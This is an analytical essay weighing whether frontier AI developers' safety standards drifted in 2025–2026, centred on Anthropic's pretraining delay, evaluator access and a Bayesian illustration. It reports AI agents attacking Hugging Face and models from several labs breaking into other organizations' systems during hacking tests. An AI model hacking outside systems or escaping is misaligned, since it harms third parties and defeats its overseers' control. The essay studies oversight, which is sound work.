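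Anthropic had also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei called that number typical of what AI tools were uncovering across the industry. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but many of them were presumably present during the 18 months that the company had been protecting its weights under the ASL-3 standard.

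### The 14-day wait

Amodei's reason for the wait is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models, which then do the same. His proposed law would stop developers from using a much more capable new model in this way for 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that Amodei presented the 14-day wait as an experiment and a small step towards such a limit.

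A blog post, techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects to the exemption for safety work. Anthropic decides which research counts as safety and which as capabilities, and the essay does not say that anyone will check the 14 days or log which jobs used the new model. The line between the two is blurred, since stopping a model from gaming its rewards, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. But the exemption has a good rationale, because it gives the people working on protections two weeks with the best tool before the people working on the next model get it. An independent log could make the rule a real constraint, but without one it depends on staff applying it honestly when they are in a hurry.

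In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it while AI increasingly took over AI research, would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Lifland also estimated that the six-week pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, but thought the forecasting model slightly underestimated this effect.

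These estimates are medians from wide distributions, and Lifland favours a much longer pause. They also measure only part of what Anthropic wanted, because the delay has still achieved something if the next model arrives just as soon but its weights are better protected against theft. But the estimates undermine the idea that postponing one training run slows a developer by close to six weeks.

### Whether an incident was behind it

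Amodei wrote that the delay did not follow a safety or security incident, or a credible concern that one had occurred. That is probably true of the weeks before the decision, but his September essay makes it harder to separate the delay from the summer's accidents. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slowing down because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, as it increasingly helped to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet, and argued that every frontier developer should act as if the attack had happened to it.

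The November delay looks like Anthropic following that advice. It is still a better sign than a pause within days of a break-in, because the immediate pressure had eased by November. Anthropic was still adding protection four months after it disclosed its own break-ins, whereas Reason would expect a drifting company to relax once things went quiet. But four months is not long, and that autumn was not quiet.

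Anthropic faced other pressure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which the company had once counted as its closest ally. A coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. On 24 November Axios reported that some AI company staff thought unreleased models were unsafe. If Anthropic's models were among those, the limit on internal use may have been a response to its own employees' worries. That would be to the company's credit, since Marshall's engineers had worried about the O-rings but could not stop a launch. It would also mean that the measures were less spontaneous than the essay suggests.

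No written rule appears to have required the decision. Anthropic dropped its general pause pledge in February, and since then it has had a duty to delay only in two scenarios that depend on its competitors. In one of them Anthropic is clearly ahead, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's remark that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic therefore chose to do roughly what the old pledge would have required, which was to stop training until security was good enough.

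Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he wants the government to be able to block releases and even internal training. According to techtrenches.dev's account of a Politico report of 16 October, Anthropic had been privately pitching a weaker draft bill to Congress. Only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state rules. After criticism, an Anthropic policy lead promised to change that part, and the November essay says that states should be free to go further. A published bill would show whether the company has changed its mind or wants a milder law than its chief executive describes in public.

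### Dates that only Anthropic knows

The sceptics' best objection is that outsiders saw neither the original start date nor the new one. Anthropic also decides when the security and alignment work is good enough for pretraining to begin. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the next six weeks on the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that somebody inside would expose a fake pause. That is a fair point, since many of Anthropic's staff joined for its safety record, but a whistleblower would need to know the original schedule, and a postponement that fell in a natural gap between pretraining runs would not look like fraud to most employees.

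Anthropic could not write its share prospectus of 26 October as freely as its other documents. In it, the company disclosed that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to better protect its weights against theft. It listed this under risks to the business and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". techtrenches.dev complains that Anthropic presented the same fact to investors as a risk and, after the listing, to everyone else as leadership.

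Both descriptions can be accurate. The prospectus helps Anthropic, because it shows that the company had chosen the delay at least five weeks before the essay. Anthropic also told investors about a slowdown while asking them for money, when most companies would prefer to talk about growth.

Buyers of newly listed shares can sue over a materially false statement in a prospectus, so Anthropic probably did not invent the delay, and techtrenches.dev accepts this. But the threat of a lawsuit works best against companies that hide bad news. Investors would have trouble showing a loss from an exaggerated delay, since the exaggeration would have made the shares look less attractive. Liability therefore does little to stop a company from describing an ordinary scheduling change as a safety measure. The prospectus, as techtrenches.dev reports it, gives only theft of the weights as the reason, and the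 alignment reason comes from the essay.

### The evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has outside evaluators on its premises who could settle the question of dates. In September Amodei promised an embedded team of them "ongoing, employee-like access", comparing them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. They would check, among other things, that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, and he called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes his admission that Anthropic's own reports, which run to hundreds of pages, could not do this because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

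By November, METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture had evaluators inside Anthropic, and CyberScoop reported that they had "employee-like access" to its models. thezvi called the original promise excellent but concluded that it had "not entirely survived contact with reality". He thought it was good that the developers were letting evaluators in, but argued that they were not showing them everything an employee would see, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets, and protecting them makes the arrangement expensive and annoying.

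METR's experience at Anthropic partly supports him. METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Redacting a report is different from refusing access, because METR had seen the evidence and could take it into account. For everyone else the effect is similar, since they have to trust METR's judgement without being able to repeat its assessment, though that is still much better than having to trust Anthropic's.

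No evaluator is known to have published the planned start of pretraining or confirmed that Anthropic moved it. Either would reveal little of commercial value, since the company has already announced the months. If the evaluators cannot report even that, they will be of limited use for the more ambitious limits Amodei wants them to police.

### New products and a rising share price

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, in the middle of its announced slowdown. Sceptics take this as a sign that the products that earned money arrived on schedule and only a training run the public could not see was delayed. They are right that the pretraining delay did not reduce Anthropic's sales that autumn, because it affects products that do not exist yet. It is also shorter than the hold on Mythos, which Amodei said in October lasted four months, according to Constantin (2026) in *I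 take responsibility*.

The release pause could cost more, because it affects models that Anthropic might otherwise be selling. It doesn't necessarily conflict with the launches of 9 November. Anthropic complained that its classifiers were not good enough for *more capable* models, so it may have judged them adequate for the 5.2 versions. Outsiders can't estimate the loss without knowing which models Anthropic held back and when they were due. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei's phrase "costly delays" but gives no figure.

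OpenAI had also lost weeks to its own pauses, which another reader of StanislavKrym's post thought made a delay easier for Anthropic to accept. OpenAI had since recovered, and by early December thezvi wrote in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra was the latest frontier model, although he still mostly preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Giving up six weeks in that position is a moderate sacrifice, but it would have been a large one if a rival had clearly been ahead.

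Anthropic's shares closed at $106.45 on the day of the essay, up 15.9 percent, as WPXI reported, and techtrenches.dev concluded that investors did not see the delay as a cost. The rise is weaker evidence of that than it looks, because investors had known about the pretraining delay since October, so most of its effect on the price should have come earlier. The index provider MSCI was also adding the stock to its global indexes at the close that day, which forced some funds to buy. The shares had been volatile too. Anthropic reached a valuation of $2 trillion on the first day of trading, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that the shares had dipped below their $83 issue price the week before and were up about 8 percent, at $98.85, early on 30 November. About half of the day's gain therefore came later, in the period that included the index purchases.

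The rise in the share price does show that announcing caution did not frighten investors. If managers learn from this that caution brings publicity without scaring off investors, such announcements will become weaker evidence against claims of drift. But Anthropic's managers chose the delay before they could know how the shares would react, and the company's prospectus had described the delay as a danger to the business.

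OpenAI issued a statement that day, *People must remain in control of the future*, under the names of Altman and Brockman. In it, the company said it would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than lose control of it, and asked other developers to promise the same. techtrenches.dev points out that the statement sets no threshold, timeline or enforcement body. It does not count as a tightening, because OpenAI held nothing back. It also counts against Amodei's theory that Anthropic's example draws others into a "Race to the Top". Events fit that theory in September, when OpenAI matched the promise on evaluators, but no rival is known to have matched the pretraining delay.

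### Twice the speed

METR's November report matters more for the drift claim than any of these arguments about motive. METR estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for around 80 percent of the speed-up, mostly by assisting researchers rather than working alone. METR found the evidence it gathered from staff very hard to interpret.

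The finding covers only tasks with a clear definition of success. It is compatible with the observation on techtrenches.dev, whose author uses coding agents every day, that some of Anthropic's newest models got worse at ordinary work over the same period. But such tasks are a large part of the safety problem. Breaking into a computer is one, because it is easy to tell whether the attack has worked.

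If METR is right, Anthropic has much less time to build protections against each new level of capability. Suppose an improvement used to take six months. At METR's lower estimate of 1.3 times the speed, the people building protections would lose about six weeks, which is how much time Anthropic has added. At twice the speed they would lose about 13 weeks, and at three times, more than 17. They would lose this time with every improvement, but Anthropic has postponed a training run only once.

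This arithmetic is rough. It is unfair to Anthropic because AI also speeds up the work on protections, which the 14-day rule is meant to favour and which now has over 100 more people. But it also assumes that a delay in pretraining stops progress altogether, and Lifland's estimate suggests that a delay barely slows it. The margin between Anthropic's protections and the danger most likely shrank during 2026, even as the company added protections. The November measures slow the decline but don't obviously reverse it.

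### January

The postponement is good evidence against the simple claim that Anthropic's standards were falling. Amodei said that the company had raised the standard for its next model, the prospectus confirms that it chose a delay, and the transfer of staff is hard to explain as a publicity move. A developer with steady standards seems perhaps two or three times as likely to do all this as one whose standards are drifting. The release pause would strengthen the evidence if Anthropic named the models, and the 14-day wait adds very little until someone outside the company can check it.

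Pretraining will begin in January 2027 at the earliest, so it is not yet known how long the restraint will last. Amodei says he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied. More broadly, he promises in the essay that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe it could not build AI safely, but thezvi objects that he does not explain how he would know that it could not. Anthropic has also not published a test that its security and alignment must pass before the run begins, so a January start could mean that the work succeeded or only that six weeks had passed.

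## What the cases share, where they differ and how much they weigh

Anthropic's postponement was the last of a dozen tightenings between May 2025 and November 2026. The table compares them on the five questions. "No known harm" means the developer knew of none at the time.

| Decision | What triggered it? | Rule or discretion? | What did it cost? | Could outsiders check? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
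| Anthropic: ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Inconclusive tests, no known harm | Mostly a rule | Engineering and computing, no known delay | Misuse protections partly, weight security hardly | Yes, and later models got it too |
| OpenAI: High in biology for ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Trend across models, no known harm | Discretion | Engineering, some wrongly blocked answers | Misuse protections yes, security no | Yes, for later models too |
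| OpenAI: delay of gpt-oss, July 2025 | A release it could not undo, no known harm | Discretion | About three weeks, no direct revenue | Three reviewers, but not the pass marks | No comparable release since |
| Google: precautions for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | An alert threshold, no known harm | Discretion | Unknown | Hardly | Yes, Google made much of it a requirement in 2026 |
| OpenAI: High in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Tests, no known harm | Discretion | Little | Yes, from OpenAI's own documents | The label did, but critics disputed the duties |
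| Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview withheld, April 2026 | Tests, no known harm | Discretion | Nine weeks of public sales | The danger yes, the restriction less so | Nine weeks; unfiltered access is still restricted |
| OpenAI and Anthropic: training pauses, July to October 2026 | Break-ins | Discretion | Weeks of research | Hardly | The pauses ended, the new monitoring stayed |
| OpenAI: limits on GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Tests, weeks after a break-in | A rule, but OpenAI chose the safeguards | Four weeks of partly halted work | Partly, through the UK institute | Yes, for GPT-6.2 Astra too |
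| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, September 2026 | Tests, days after an escape | Discretion | An upgrade, some weeks late | Hardly | The successor shared one fault |
| Google: staged release of Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Google's own findings | Discretion | Thirteen days of wider sales | Hardly | Thirteen days; the unguarded version is still restricted |
| Meta: delay of Muse, 2026 | Unknown | Discretion | "Several months", according to Meta | No | Unknown |
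| Anthropic: pretraining postponed, November 2026 | Its own judgement, months after break-ins | Discretion | At least six weeks | The prospectus confirms a delay but not the dates | Too early to know |

### Timing, rules, cost and duration

The six decisions made before any known harm all date from before July 2026. Every dated decision after that followed the attack on Hugging Face. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists two cases of models breaking out besides those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta disclosed on 5 August that a Muse model had hacked another company, after a mistake in a test by Irregular gave it internet access. Google reported on 18 September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. So Zuckerberg described Meta's safety delay six weeks after Meta disclosed a break-in, and Google staged the release of Argon twelve days after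 disclosing its own. This timing makes both decisions look less far-sighted.

Written rules required few of these changes. One required ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, and another required safeguards for GPT-6 Astra. In both cases the developer also eased the most inconvenient part of its own framework. Anthropic excluded some insiders from the threats its security standard covers, and OpenAI let some work on Astra continue.

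An outsider can confirm the length of a delay only if the developer announced a date beforehand. OpenAI had done so for gpt-oss, but it was giving that model away. Its October plan for GPT-6.1 Astra became public only with the news that OpenAI had dropped it. Anthropic has not published its original plans for Mythos Preview, but anyone could see that the public was unable to buy the model for nine weeks. Anthropic also published a 244-page system card for it, as the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* points out, whereas OpenAI published none for GPT-6.1 Astra. The Mythos hold is therefore the best-supported sacrifice in the table, though nobody outside Anthropic can say how large it was.

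The measures that burden companies least have lasted longest. ASL-3 protections and OpenAI's High label in biology have been in force for more than a year, while the measures that delayed a product or a training run ended after days or weeks. This is partly unavoidable, because delays, unlike filters, are meant to end. But we would also see this pattern if companies kept only the protections that burdened them little.

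### The argument for giving them weight

People who think the tightenings matter point to what the companies gave up. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points. If that is true, Anthropic was making such sacrifices before the pressure of 2026. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the new technology was.

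Some of the cost may be visible in Anthropic's accounts. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the share prospectus, thezvi called revenue growth of 45 percent over the third quarter of 2026 disappointing and listed "data retention issues" with Fable among the reasons. Anthropic retains that data to help detect attacks, so this safety measure probably put off some business customers. Nobody has separated its effect from the other reasons thezvi gave, unpopular Claude models and a strong rival.

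The theory of costly signals explains why a sacrifice should persuade us more than a promise. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes four ways to make a commitment credible:

- Tying hands: making a public promise that would be embarrassing or expensive to break.
- Sunk costs: paying at the start, whatever happens afterwards.
- Installment costs: accepting a cost that continues into the future.
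- Reducible costs: paying up front for something that may later earn the money back.

Anthropic's work on more than 100 security controls was largely a sunk cost, and OpenAI's new monitoring, which keeps using computing power, is an installment cost. Public promises, which are meant to tie a company's hands, have worked worst. Anthropic was criticized for withdrawing its pledge to pause in February 2026, but nine months later it completed the largest share offering on record. If a company can break a promise with so little harm to itself, the promise was never a strong signal. This is a reason to give more weight to what the companies did than to what they wrote in their frameworks.

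The timing of the early decisions also counts against claims of drift. Drifting organizations seldom act before somebody proves a danger, because the lack of proof lets them continue. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each added protections to a model while admitting that they had no proof of danger.

Anthropic also opened its records to outside evaluators without being sure of a favorable verdict. It gave METR a private version of its August 2026 Risk Report and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam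 McCandlish said this work with METR began well before the company promised to embed evaluators in September. So neither that promise nor the surrounding argument about slowing down prompted the review.

### The argument against

Rasmussen and Reason both expect drifting organizations to tighten their standards from time to time, so even a long list of tightenings does not refute them. A critic would add that the list gets less informative as it grows. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper on how AI developers show good intentions, examines how easily someone could send a signal without doing what it stands for, and how its meaning shifts when people have an incentive to abuse it. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, no other developer had activated similar ones, and Anthropic could have kept quiet about its doubts. By September 2026, restricting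 a model's strongest hacking tools had become normal.

Developers can also raise a label while reducing the duties attached to it. OpenAI moved from High to Critical in cybersecurity within seven months, but at each step it decided for itself what the label required. A developer can also avoid a label that would bring duties with it. Since April 2026, Anthropic has counted a model as crossing its threshold for automated research if AI doubles the rate of progress. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

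Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version that METR had read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a figure of 1.97. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the evaluators' later report that the threshold "has already been crossed".

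Crossing this threshold would require Anthropic to get an outside review and could require it to delay. The 1.97 figure is below two, and Anthropic's best guess was lower still. But in May 2025 its rule was to treat a model it could not clear as having crossed the threshold. In August 2026 it had a similar doubt about a different threshold and told the public that it was on the safe side.

Critics also argue that the safety margin is shrinking, and Anthropic treats this as possible. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the company's warning in its prospectus that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". The warning alone is weak evidence, because companies list many unlikely dangers in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of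 risks*, the finance professor Jay Ritter noted that long lists are common. The warning is stronger evidence when combined with thezvi's reading of the same prospectus, in which Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A company with that plan has a strong reason to let its models improve faster than its protections.

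Some critics think Anthropic's record was poor well before 2025. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of them argues that its leaders broke or quietly abandoned several safety commitments. The main example is that they gave early investors and staff the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, then released models the company described as the most advanced available. This argument is hard to test because it rests on impressions rather than a written rule. If it is right, the most important loosening happened before the first tightening in the table.

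techtrenches.dev adds that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 always came close to a product launch or a financing event. The dates are right, but the pattern is weaker than it looks. Anthropic released a new model every month or two that year while preparing to list its shares, so a warning on almost any date would have come close to one or the other.

### An illustrative calculation

The two arguments differ mostly on how often a drifting developer would act as these companies did. The figures here are invented to show where that difference matters. They start from a 50 percent chance that a developer is drifting. Each ratio divides the probability of such actions if a developer is drifting by their probability if it is not, so a ratio below 1 counts against drift.

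| Observation | Probability if drifting | Probability if not | Ratio | Chance of drift afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cheap tightening | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 43% |
| A costly tightening that comes before any harm and that outsiders can check | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 20% |
| A loosening | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 71% |
| All three | | | 0.47 | 32% |

To combine the three, multiply their ratios, which gives about 0.47. Odds of 0.47 to 1 are a chance of 0.47 divided by 1.47, or 32 percent. A developer that did one of each would therefore come out as probably not drifting, though far from cleared. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers:

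| Change | Chance of drift after all three |
|---|---|
| No change | 32% |
| Drifting developers make cheap tightenings as often as steady ones (0.8) | 38% |
| Drifting developers make the costly tightening twice as often (0.2) | 48% |
| Drifting developers make the costly tightening three times as often (0.3) | 58% |
| Steady developers also loosen rules quite often (0.4) | 19% |
| The developer loosens a second rule | 54% |
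| The starting chance of drift is 25% | 14% |
| The starting chance of drift is 75% | 58% |

Tightening that requires little sacrifice, such as a new filter or label, has a small effect on the estimate. Even if it is no evidence either way, the chance of drift rises only from 32 to 38 percent, so it is not worth arguing about each instance. The estimate is much more sensitive to how often drifting developers make a large sacrifice. If they do so just over 21 percent of the time instead of 10, the chance of drift is back at 50 percent.

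This is why the unanswered questions about Mythos Preview matter so much. This case best fits the second row, since Anthropic withheld the model before any known harm, outsiders confirmed that it was unusually good at hacking, and everyone could see that it was not on sale. But if Anthropic was short of computing capacity that spring, a drifting company could easily have done the same, and the right figure might be 0.3 instead of 0.1.

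The other assumption that decides the result is how likely a steady developer is to loosen its rules. Defenders think a good company revises its rules as it learns, which would justify a figure of 0.4 or higher. Critics reply that a steady company would tighten its rules as well as loosen them, and would rarely drop the ones that could stop it.

### Why the cases cannot simply be multiplied

Multiplying the ratios from all dozen cases would give a number nobody should believe, because the cases come from two companies and Anthropic's restraint is weak evidence about OpenAI's standards. Suppose that ASL-3 and OpenAI's biology designation each favour a steady developer by 3 to 1, the Mythos hold by 4 to 1, the withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra by 2 to 1 and the November delay by 2.5 to 1. Multiplied together, these five alone would favour steadiness by 180 to 1, which would cut the chance of drift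 from even odds to about half a percent.

Cases from the same company are not independent, because the same few people made the decisions for similar reasons. If Amodei is trying to win the trust of regulators, staff and customers through visible caution, then ASL-3, the Mythos hold and the November delay may all follow from that strategy. One tightening that required a sacrifice would lower the chance of drift from 50 to 20 percent, and a second, independent one would lower it to 6 percent. If the second was bound to follow from the first, the chance would stay at 20 percent. The right figure is somewhere between 6 and 20 percent.

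The critics' evidence has the same problem. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and revised it four times by July. Counting only the rewrite as a loosening gives a 71 percent chance of drift, while counting four separate loosenings gives 98 percent. Decisions at different companies are connected too. Google took its precaution with Deep Think after two rivals had done the same, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in the same summer, under the same public pressure.

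Selective publication distorts the ratios too. Suppose that steady developers announce nine in ten of their loosenings and drifting ones only four in ten. With the earlier figures, the probability of an announced loosening is then 0.20 for a drifting developer and 0.18 for a steady one, so an announced loosening is almost no evidence of drift. The probability of an unannounced loosening is 0.30 for a drifting developer and 0.02 for a steady one, so if outsiders discover one, it favours drift by 15 to 1.

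How a loosening came to light is therefore important evidence. Anthropic gave up its pause pledge openly, so critics should probably treat this as a weaker sign of drift than they do. It recorded the insider exclusion in a public change log but called it minor, which is a worse sign. Anthropic's uncertainty about its research threshold was not a loosening, but it was the kind of thing companies leave out, and the public learned the extent of it only because METR had seen the private report.

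Other information has come out only under pressure. Google disclosed the Gemini break-ins after the Wall Street Journal inquired about them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported that, according to the prospectus, Anthropic's four models had spent 10 to 34 hours per session in the break-ins. It called the incidents previously undisclosed, although their number matches the four that Anthropic had already reported.

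Redactions limit even the outside reviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing the details would help others go faster. That is a good reason, but the public cannot tell whether a given redaction was made for that reason or because it was convenient for Anthropic.

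A decision's triggers can also be hidden. Nolan reported that, on the weekend before Amodei's November essay, rumours spread that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. Anthropic did not confirm the rumours, and some experts thought them overblown. They can't explain the pretraining delay, which Anthropic had already disclosed in October, but if true, they might explain why it limited its staff's use of one model.

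Missing information can also make companies look worse than they are. *AI Roundup 147*, a newsletter, mentions in half a sentence that Google released Gemini 3 Deep Think "after delays for safety evaluations". If that is accurate, it is another case of tightening, and Google got almost no credit for it. Smaller developers may have made similar decisions that nobody wrote about.

Anthropic and OpenAI account for nine of the twelve rows in the table, and only four companies appear in it, although twelve had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025. Even if the calculation showed no drift at Anthropic, it would not show the same for the industry. Critics can't generalize to the industry either, because most of the documented loosenings come from the same two companies, which publish the most about their rules.

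### Which claims of drift survive

The cases count most strongly against the claim that standards simply fell, which is hard to defend for protections against misuse by customers. Between 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI covered more subjects with their filters, applied them to more models and kept their strongest hacking tools from the public. Anthropic also twice held back something valuable when no rule required it to.

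A narrower claim of drift still holds, because the companies mostly loosened the rules that would have constrained them most. Anthropic's actions in November partly make up for the pledge it gave up in February, but it can reverse them at any time. Its conduct is better evidence against drift than OpenAI's, but it also weakened its written commitments more. Readers who judge by conduct will therefore trust Anthropic more, though the commitments that bind each company give reason to be disappointed in both.

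The cases provide little evidence about whether the safety margin is shrinking, and the few comparable figures are mixed. OpenAI's jailbreak tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra was better protected against misuse than GPT-5.6 Sol, while the UK institute's simulations suggest that it was more dangerous when acting on its own. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving gives some reason to think the margin is shrinking.

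The claim that standards were too low from the beginning also stands, and the events of 2026 strengthened it. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all broke into other organizations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Irregular was involved in the tests at two of the companies, so these are not four independent failures. Even so, when four developers with different frameworks make such similar mistakes within one year, the most likely explanation is that none of them ever had an adequate standard for testing models that can hack. Drift would mean that they once tested more safely, and nobody has produced evidence of that.
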